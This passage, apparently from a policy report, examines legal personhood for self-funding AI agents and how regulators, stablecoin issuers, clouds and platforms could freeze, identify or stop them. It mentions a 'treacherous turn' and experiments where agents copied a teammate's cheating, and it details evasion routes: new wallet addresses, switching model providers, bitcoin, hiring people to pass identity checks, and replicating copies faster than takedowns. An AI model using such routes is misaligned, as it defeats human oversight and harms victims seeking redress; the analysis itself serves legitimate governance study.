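Arbel and colleagues also respond to two objections from people who study AI risk. The first concerns a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to ignore the law. An A-corp might help such a system by giving it a legal way to get rich. They give three main replies:

- Legal ownership keeps the system's wealth where governments can see it and confiscate it.
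- A system that can earn money legally has less to gain from breaking the law.
- Other A-corps that profit from trade have a reason to help stop one that threatens it.

The first reply holds for a bank account or a car, but a government might see money in a blockchain wallet and still be unable to seize it. The second reply is weakest in the case the objection describes, because a system that can defeat the authorities no longer needs their permission to keep its money.

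The third reply assumes that the other A-corps would behave differently from the dangerous one. If they all ran the same model, they might all fail in the same way. Vaid's experiments also give some reason for doubt, because most agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted then cheated too. Arbel and colleagues recognise the danger of uniform goals and suggest that lawmakers could require developers to train their models differently. They do not claim that A-corps would solve the whole problem.

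The other objection is that successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy and gradually leave people with little power. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation have to go to someone, and might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on wages, which can lead people to work less, because software may not respond that way. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries or allow only A-corps with good safety records to grow.

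These are reasonable policies, but they require governments to regulate the businesses that produce much of their tax revenue. Large human-run companies already lobby against such rules, and the owners of large A-corps could do the same. The A-corp also does not prevent inequality among people. Someone who owned 10,000 taxis, each making a surplus of €15 a day, would receive €150,000 a day before tax.

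### Limited personhood as a liability shield

Qu and colleagues discuss a narrower kind of personhood for self-sovereign agents, one without human-like rights. Victims could sue the agent, and courts could fine it or order it to stop. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond. This is meant to give courts a lasting defendant that can hold assets.

They warn that full personhood could become a "liability shield". Someone could put a dangerous business in a machine's name, keep the profits and leave the machine liable for any harm. To prevent this, they propose keeping the people behind an agent liable.

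The difference matters to the pedestrian with a €1 million claim. Suppose the taxi and its wallet are worth €45,000 in total, and leave aside insurance and any claim against the carmaker.

| Legal arrangement | First €45,000 | Remaining €955,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi belongs to an ordinary company | The company | The shareholders, only in exceptional cases or if they were at fault |
| The taxi is a full legal person, with no further rule | The taxi | Nobody |
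| An A-corp owns the taxi | The A-corp | The owners, only in exceptional cases or if they were at fault |
| The taxi is a limited person, as Qu and colleagues describe | The taxi | People who materially enabled its deployment or benefited from it |

The pedestrian could recover about as much from an A-corp as from an ordinary company, because Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability for its owners. They argue that limited liability would encourage people to register and that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody. They also expect courts to "pierce the veil" (make owners pay the company's debts) when an A-corp has too little capital. They do not propose a minimum capital requirement, and they are open to unlimited liability if experience shows a need.

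### The case against personhood

One objection is that a court cannot punish software as it can punish a person. Arbel and colleagues recall that jurists once had the same worry about companies, which have "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Fines still influence companies, but partly because the people who run them can also lose their jobs or go to prison. A company run only by software has no such people, so a court could punish it only through its money.

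Copying weakens the penalties further. A court could dissolve an A-corp and sell its car, but the owner could put a copy of the software in another car and register it under a new number. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs and practical inconvenience to discourage people from creating many A-corps. They point out that the telephone company AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

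*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite on another point, provides a counterexample from the taxi business. A New York cab had hit a pedestrian. According to the complaint, the man behind the business had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that a company's lack of assets was not enough by itself to make its shareholder pay. If a fleet owner found it worthwhile to form ten companies on paper in the 1960s, the owner of a fleet of self-driving taxis might well form one for each car.

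Existing law also does much of what personhood is meant to do. People can sue the company that owns the account taxi and the wallet taxi, and they can sue the carmaker under product liability law. Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself. The court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim, although the ship owns nothing and cannot make a contract. A legislature could create a similar procedure for abandoned taxis without making them persons.

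Personhood would make the most difference to the ownerless taxi, which could then buy insurance and demand a refund from a dishonest charging station. But somebody would still have to instruct a lawyer on its behalf and check that it was insured. If the state has to appoint a person to do this, it could put that person in charge of the taxi under ordinary law, without making the taxi a legal person.

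### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that all three states stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the legislation-tracking website FastDemocracy, the word "person" in the state's code now "does not include artificial intelligence, a computer algorithm, a software program", hardware or any other machine. The law firm Orrick says the law also excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person".

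| State | Status | Effect on AI | Can a company still own the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | In force | No recognition as a legal person | Yes |
| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | Excluded from the definition of "person" | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House in March 2026, not known to be law | No legal personhood | Probably |
| Ohio | Bill in committee | No personhood, property or management role | Yes, but AI could not manage the company |

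Lawmakers in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington have introduced bills that copy Utah's list of 11 things that cannot be persons. The Washington bill lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Its sponsor was responding to a vote in the city of Everett to give a river legal rights, so machines that earn money were not the main concern.

Other sponsors have been concerned about AI itself. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and presented the bill as a way to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. Qu and colleagues gave a similar warning. But a company can avoid paying for an accident without AI personhood by putting the taxi in a subsidiary with few assets, and most of these laws don't prevent that.

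A company is a legal person in its own right, whoever or whatever makes its decisions. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists companies' appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives among the reasons for a bill against AI personhood. But Tennessee also has a statute that recognises decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which Arbel and colleagues describe as entities that an algorithm can govern. Software in Tennessee can therefore help run a legal person even though it cannot be one. Excluding AI from "natural person" might still keep it out of any post that company law reserves for humans.

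For the same reason, these laws would not clearly invalidate an A-corp or a memberless LLC. The legal person would be the company, not the software. A later legislature could also amend or repeal these laws and create A-corps.

An article in The Regulatory Review criticises the laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for review as the science develops. It suggests that Oklahoma could have banned AI personhood for ten years and then required a new vote. The article is mainly about consciousness, but a review would also make sense for the practical argument for personhood, because the need for a defendant depends on how many ownerless machines appear.

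### Ohio's bill and holding entities

Ohio's bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, goes much further. Its central rule is "No AI system shall be granted the status of person". The bill would also bar AI systems from owning property, including digital assets, and from bearing liability. That would rule out even the limited personhood that Qu and colleagues discuss.

The bill is also the only one of these measures known to deal directly with companies run by software. An AI system could not "serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company or other legal entity, and any such appointment would be void. Ohio law would therefore rule out an A-corp with an AI manager. A memberless LLC might avoid the ban by appointing no manager and binding itself to follow the program's decisions, but a court could well decide that the program had a "similar role".

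The bill would still let an ordinary company own an AI system, because its definition of an owner expressly includes corporations. A company with human managers could therefore own the taxi and let its software choose charging stations. Ohio might not be able to stop software from managing a company formed in Virginia, since Virginia law would normally govern that company's internal affairs.

The bill would in some cases let victims collect damages from the people behind a company. A pedestrian could ask a court to pierce the corporate veil by showing that someone had deliberately underfunded an AI-related company to avoid paying damages. This rule might cover a fleet owner who put each taxi in a separate company with minimal assets, but the pedestrian would have to prove that intent.

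The bill's most important rule for the ownerless taxi would attribute everything an AI system earns to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The developer, deployer and operator could be three different people. If the company that deployed the taxi had dissolved and nobody was operating it, the software's developer might be the only one left. The developer could then face claims over money it had never received and could not spend, because the only key was in the taxi.

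The Ohio legislature had not passed the bill as of the latest available information. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 but no vote. TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against the bill at the last hearing.

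## How a self-funding machine can be identified, frozen or stopped

A court can order the wallet taxi's company to switch the taxi off. The ownerless taxi has nobody to receive such an order, but it buys everything it needs from firms that have owners and addresses. Any of these firms can refuse to serve it, by choice or because a court or regulator requires them to.

### What the taxi depends on

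The times in this table are rough estimates of how soon the taxi would lose the service once the firm or authority acted. Getting a court order first could add anything from hours to months.

| Who can act | Legal order or private decision | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Freezes the tokens because of a court order, sanctions or its own terms | Minutes |
| Exchange | Closes the account after a court order or a failed identity check | Minutes |
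| AI model provider | Cancels the taxi's access for breaking its terms | Seconds |
| Cloud host | Shuts down the server after a court order, a breach of terms or an unpaid bill | Minutes, or days if it gives notice |
| Mobile network | Disconnects the car after a court order or an unpaid bill | Minutes to hours |
| Charging company | Refuses to sell electricity | At once, but the taxi runs until its battery is empty |
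| Repair shop | Refuses the job | Weeks or months, when a part fails |
| Vehicle registry | Cancels the registration, for example because the car has no insurance | Days to weeks |
| Insurer | Cancels the policy or declines to renew it | Weeks, or the end of the policy year |

Some of the fastest measures are also the easiest to get around. If a model provider cancels the taxi's access, the software can switch to another provider or to a free model on its own computer. It can also try another charging company or garage. Cancelling the registration takes longer but is harder to get around, because the software cannot switch to another registry and any police officer can check the taxi's number plate. The police could then tow the car.

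A sudden cut-off can be dangerous. If the mobile network disconnected the car on a motorway, its passengers would depend on the software to pull over safely without remote help. A sensible order would stop new bookings first, let the current ride finish and then cut off charging.

Anyone who wants to stop a purely digital agent has to target its money, its model or its servers, because it has no number plate and needs no garage, insurer or registry.

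### How an issuer freezes stablecoins

A stablecoin's smart contract keeps a record of how many tokens each address holds, and the issuer usually controls that contract. A rule that the US Treasury proposed in April 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), describes the powers this gives many issuers. Applied to the taxi, a freeze would work like this:

1. An investigator gives the issuer the taxi's address and a court order.
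2. The issuer instructs the smart contract to block that address.
3. The taxi signs a €20 payment to a charging station as usual. The signature is valid, but the contract refuses to move the tokens.
4. If the order requires it, the issuer "burns" the blocked tokens, which removes them from circulation for good, and issues the same amount to a victim or the authorities.

The last step does not require the taxi's private key, so an issuer with this power could recover the money even if the only copy of the key were in sealed hardware or the chip had broken.

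A freeze applies to an address, not to the car. It would lock up the taxi's €5,000 in savings, but the software could create a new address and ask the next passengers to pay there. Two average fares of €15 would cover the day's electricity. Investigators would have to find and freeze the new address too, which would be easier if a passenger or the charging company told them about it. This sort of control, which Hu and Fangting call "quarantine rather than culling", deprives the agent of its money but leaves its software intact.

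### What the GENIUS Act requires

U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) makes the power to freeze a condition of doing business. A licensed American issuer may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to comply with any "lawful order", and does comply. The Act defines this as a final order under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, that

- requires the issuer to seize, freeze or burn stablecoins or prevent their transfer;
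- identifies the stablecoins or accounts "with reasonable particularity";
- is open to review or appeal.

An order of this kind binds the issuer, so it works even if the holder is not a legal person. The order has to identify the tokens but not their owner. The right to appeal is of little use to the ownerless taxi, however, because its software cannot go to court.

An injured pedestrian might not be able to use this route. A judgment for damages normally comes from a state court under state law, so it may not count as a lawful order under the Act. The issuer might still have to obey the judgment under other rules.

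The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the regulator of national banks has completed its rules on reserves, redemption and supervision, which take effect the same day. It left money laundering and sanctions to separate rules. The Treasury's April proposal on those subjects would take effect a year after it is finalized, so not before the summer of 2027.

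The Act sets no general deadline for a freeze. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the Treasury regards a seizure warrant as the typical lawful order, and that such warrants often set their own time limit.

Foreign issuers face a slower sanction. If one ignores a lawful order after written notice, the Treasury can ban American trading platforms from handling its tokens. The ban starts 30 days after the government publishes it, under the U.S. Code's *Title 12 Banks and Banking*. A taxi's software could spend its whole balance in that time. O'Donoghue reports in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal* that the Treasury has also proposed requiring foreign issuers to have the technology to obey American orders. It is considering whether platforms should check that a token's smart contract can seize, freeze and burn tokens.

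### Tokens without an issuer, and the DAO theft

Qu and colleagues write that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the level of the network itself. That is true, but a stablecoin issuer can make its coins unusable without disabling the wallet that holds them. The limit matters more for bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to do this. A court can order an exchange to hand over bitcoin that it keeps for a customer, or order a person to reveal a key, but neither order would help if the only key is in the taxi's sealed hardware.

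Avoiding an issuer would make the taxi's finances less secure. If it kept its €300 reserve in bitcoin and the price fell by 30%, the chance that it would ever run out of money would rise from 8% to 17%, based on the earlier figures for its daily income. It would also need charging stations that accept bitcoin, or a service that exchanges bitcoin for something the stations accept.

People have reversed a theft on a blockchain without the thief's key, but only by changing the blockchain. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and held about 14% of all ether in 2016. In June of that year, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, during which Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software that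 moved the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

The change took effect in July 2016, but each computer's operator had to choose whether to install it. Most did, while a minority objected that nobody should rewrite a blockchain's history and kept running the old version. The network split in two, and the theft was never reversed on the smaller one, now called Ethereum Classic.

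Hu and Fangting cite the case to show how hard it is to stop even one harmful contract. It also shows that people can stop "unstoppable" code if those who run it agree to run something else. They agreed in this case because a large share of Ethereum's money was at stake and the delay gave them time to act, but they would not split a network to stop a taxi that held €5,000.

### Suing the money

American prosecutors can use civil forfeiture to bring a case against property instead of a person. In June 2025 the Department of Justice filed *United States v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT*, alleging that the tokens came from investment fraud and that a laundering network had moved them through hundreds of thousands of transactions. Another case named nine wallets at Tether and seven at the exchange Binance as defendants, and led to the forfeiture of about $2 million linked to the financing of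 Hamas.

This procedure suits an ownerless machine because the case can go ahead even if the owner is unknown. The government announces the seizure, and anyone who claims the property must come forward and defend the claim. If nobody does, the government can win by default. The taxi's software could not make a claim, though a dead owner's heirs could.

Forfeiture requires a link to a crime, and the property goes first to the government. It would suit a taxi that had laundered money better than one that had hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian would do better to ask a court to seize and sell the car, which is worth €40,000, eight times what the wallet holds. The court should deal with the wallet before the sale, because a buyer who replaced the car's computer could destroy the only key to the wallet. Any bitcoin in it would then be lost, though if the tokens were a stablecoin, the issuer might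 be able to replace them.

### Which firms must know their customer

Issuers that can freeze any wallet often do not know who owns a given one. US customer identification rules apply when somebody opens an account, and software that holds its own key has no account with anyone.

Banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures firms have the strictest duties. They must verify each customer's identity, record how they did so and check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists. Money transmitters, which include crypto exchanges, have lighter duties, such as collecting identifying information for transfers above $3,000. Stablecoin issuers now have the lighter duties too, but *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposal from the Treasury's financial-crime bureau (FinCEN) and four other agencies, would impose the stricter ones.

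All these rules assume that the customer is a person or an organisation. If the wallet taxi's company opens an account at an exchange, the exchange must identify the company, even if only the software uses the account. The ownerless taxi has no person or organisation behind it for the exchange to identify, so the exchange would have to refuse it an account.

The proposals leave self-held wallets largely outside the identity checks. Issuers would have to check people who deal with them directly, for example to exchange tokens for dollars, but not people who receive the tokens from somebody else. One of the Treasury's examples of such indirect use is a person paying a shop from a self-held wallet, much like the taxi paying a charging station. The agencies considered a "global" duty to check every holder but rejected it, at least provisionally, as unfeasible, according to *Treasury, agencies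 propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026).

Spending its own money does not make the taxi a regulated firm either. Allen and colleagues describe 2013 guidance that treats businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that, after six years, FinCEN withdrew a plan to collect more identity information on cross-border payments and to apply this to cryptocurrency.

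The sanctions rules in the April proposal would go further, requiring an issuer to block tokens in which a sanctioned person has an interest, even if they sit in a stranger's wallet, because the issuer controls them through its smart contract. An issuer that unknowingly missed such a wallet could owe a civil penalty. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it is unclear how an issuer would recognise a sanctioned person whose address is not on any list.

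An investigator can learn a lot about an unidentified wallet from whoever it pays. The charging company probably converts its stablecoins to ordinary money at an exchange, which knows the company's name. The company can then say which car plugged in at the time of the payment. This works less well for a digital agent that buys computing from anonymous sellers.

### Amazon, JPMorgan and "know your agent"

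Private firms can block agents without waiting for a rule. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it about two weeks later. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about the service and that Muse did not identify itself as an AI agent. Meta replied that Muse had no access to passwords or payment methods and that users approved every transaction. Those safeguards operate inside Muse, so Amazon could not check them. JPMorgan Chase has also barred outside agents from its customers' accounts, citing doubts about identity and liability.

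Both firms were turning away agents that have human users. An ownerless agent would probably fare worse, because it has no customer and changing its software would not provide one.

"Know your agent" schemes are supposed to answer such objections. Wagman describes them as verifying whose agent is acting and what that person has authorised it to do. One example is x401, a protocol from the Boston identity company Proof. Before approving a transaction, a website can use x401 to require proof of whom the agent represents, backed by a government identity document and a biometric signature.

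| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| x402 payment signature | Someone or something with the key approved the payment | Who that was |
| AP2 mandate | What the user authorised | Whether the software understood the user |
| x401 check | Which verified person the agent represents | Whether the agent follows that person's wishes |
| ERC-8004 registration | Which wallet controls the entry | Who controls the wallet, and whether the service works |
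| Number plate | Which car it is and who registered it | What software is driving, and whether the keeper still exists |

The ERC-8004 entry is especially weak as identification because it is a token that the holder can sell. Xiong and colleagues explain that the register requires a signature from any new wallet before listing it as the agent's payment address, and clears that address when the entry is transferred. The signature requirement keeps an owner from listing a stranger's wallet. But a buyer also gets the agent's old ratings and does not have to run the same software. A planned third register, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on the blockchains Xiong and colleagues studied in May 2026.

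The certificate an A-corp would carry is stronger because a public authority would keep the record of the A-corp's human owners. The vehicle register already does something similar for the taxi.

An ownerless taxi would fail an x401 check if it didn't present a false user. But it might pay someone to pose as its user. The check would then correctly identify a person who knows nothing about the taxi, though the police would still have someone to question.

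### When new copies start faster than others disappear

Freezing a single agent's money and refusing its purchases can stop it. A family of copies is harder to stop because, under Qu and colleagues' condition, it survives as long as new copies start faster than copies can be taken down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown).

Suppose each copy earns $5 a day after its costs and needs $50 to start another. Each copy can then start a new one every ten days, which adds about 10% a day to the total. If cloud hosts remove 5% of the copies each day, the number of copies grows by 5% a day, and ten become about 43 within a month. If the hosts remove 15% a day, the ten fall to about two in the same period.

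A family can also meet the condition and still die out through bad luck. If copies start and stop independently of one another at constant rates, the chance that a family of *n* copies eventually disappears is

(λ_takedown / λ_spawn)ⁿ

If copies are removed at a rate of 5% and replicate at a rate of 10%, the chance of eventually eliminating them all is 50% starting from one copy but about 0.1% starting from ten. Removing an agent early is therefore much more effective than trying to remove its copies later.

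The assumption that the copies are independent favors the agent. If all the copies keep their money in the same stablecoin at linked addresses, the issuer can freeze every wallet at once. If they all use the same model, its provider can cut them all off. The copies would have to use different suppliers to avoid this, which would probably raise their costs.

The agent must also earn the $50, because a copy that only breaks even cannot pay for another. λ_spawn is therefore zero unless somebody donates the money. Lack of income has been the more common obstacle so far. Tiphis's child agents, for example, all stopped without any reported effort to remove them.

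Qu and colleagues suggest making conditions less favourable to such agents instead of regulating the software directly. Cloud hosts could watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental, which would raise the removal rate, λ_takedown. They could also charge fully automated customers more or require a human to confirm some steps, which would lower the copying rate, λ_spawn. In the example, a $50 deposit for each new server would double the price of a copy and halve the copying rate to 5% a day. That would only match the removal rate, so the family would eventually die out. A human check is less reliable, because an agent can hire someone to pass it.

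A car can hardly meet the condition. With a surplus of €15 a day, the taxi would need more than seven years to buy a second car for €40,000.

| | Family of 100 software copies | Family of 100 taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one more | $50 | €40,000 |
| Daily surplus of each | $5 | €15 |
| New ones at first | 10 a day | About 14 a year |
| Removals needed to stop growth | 10 a day | About one every 26 days |

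Ordinary crashes might remove taxis faster than that. Each new car would also require a factory willing to sell it, registration and insurance, and someone could refuse at any of these steps. A software copy needs only one host willing to take its money, and that host may be in a country that court orders don't reach.

### What control costs

Every means of stopping a harmful machine can also stop a harmless one. Suppose 100,000 machines hold their own wallets and 100 of them are criminal. A screening program that flags 90% of the criminal machines and 1% of the others would freeze the wallets of 90 criminal machines and 999 harmless ones. Although the program sounds accurate, more than nine in ten of its freezes would be mistakes.

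Between 2015 and November 2025, the Treasury's sanctions office received about 5,800 reports of blocked property that named a specific stablecoin, but nobody has published how many of those blocks were errors. An issuer that can owe a penalty for a wallet it did not know about has good reason to freeze wallets when in doubt.

An outsider can also make a legitimate wallet look suspicious. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, someone used the service to send small amounts of ether to hundreds of addresses, including some that belonged to celebrities. The website of the lending service Aave then blocked some of the recipients, though they could not have refused the money. A rival could get a taxi's wallet blocked in the same way. The wallet taxi's company could pay the bills from its bank account and complain to the issuer, but the ownerless taxi would have no one to complain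 on its behalf.

Better identification would reduce these mistakes but also reduce privacy. If every seller required a check like x401, a person whose assistant bought a hundred articles at a cent each would have their verified identity attached to all hundred purchases. Passengers would lose more privacy than readers, because a public blockchain already records when an address paid the taxi, and anyone who could connect the address to a name would learn when that person travelled. A seller could limit the loss of privacy by asking for identification only above a certain sum.

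Controlling machines through payments and platforms also gives a few firms great power. Circle or Tether could shut a machine out of much of the market for automated payments. The GENIUS Act requires lawful orders to be open to appeal, but it gives no such protection when a firm acts under its own terms of use. Amazon blocked Muse without a court order. It had security reasons, but it also has its own shopping assistant, and customers cannot easily tell which motive mattered more.

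Strict rules can also drive the agents that most need watching to services that ignore those rules. An agent that expects a freeze can keep its savings in bitcoin, and one that fails an identity check can look for a host that does not check. Honest agents would bear the cost of the checks, while investigators might lose track of some dishonest ones. However, a less regulated service may be more expensive, less reliable or itself fraudulent. The taxi would find it much harder to escape, because it has to charge, find passengers and park in a city where the police can see it.
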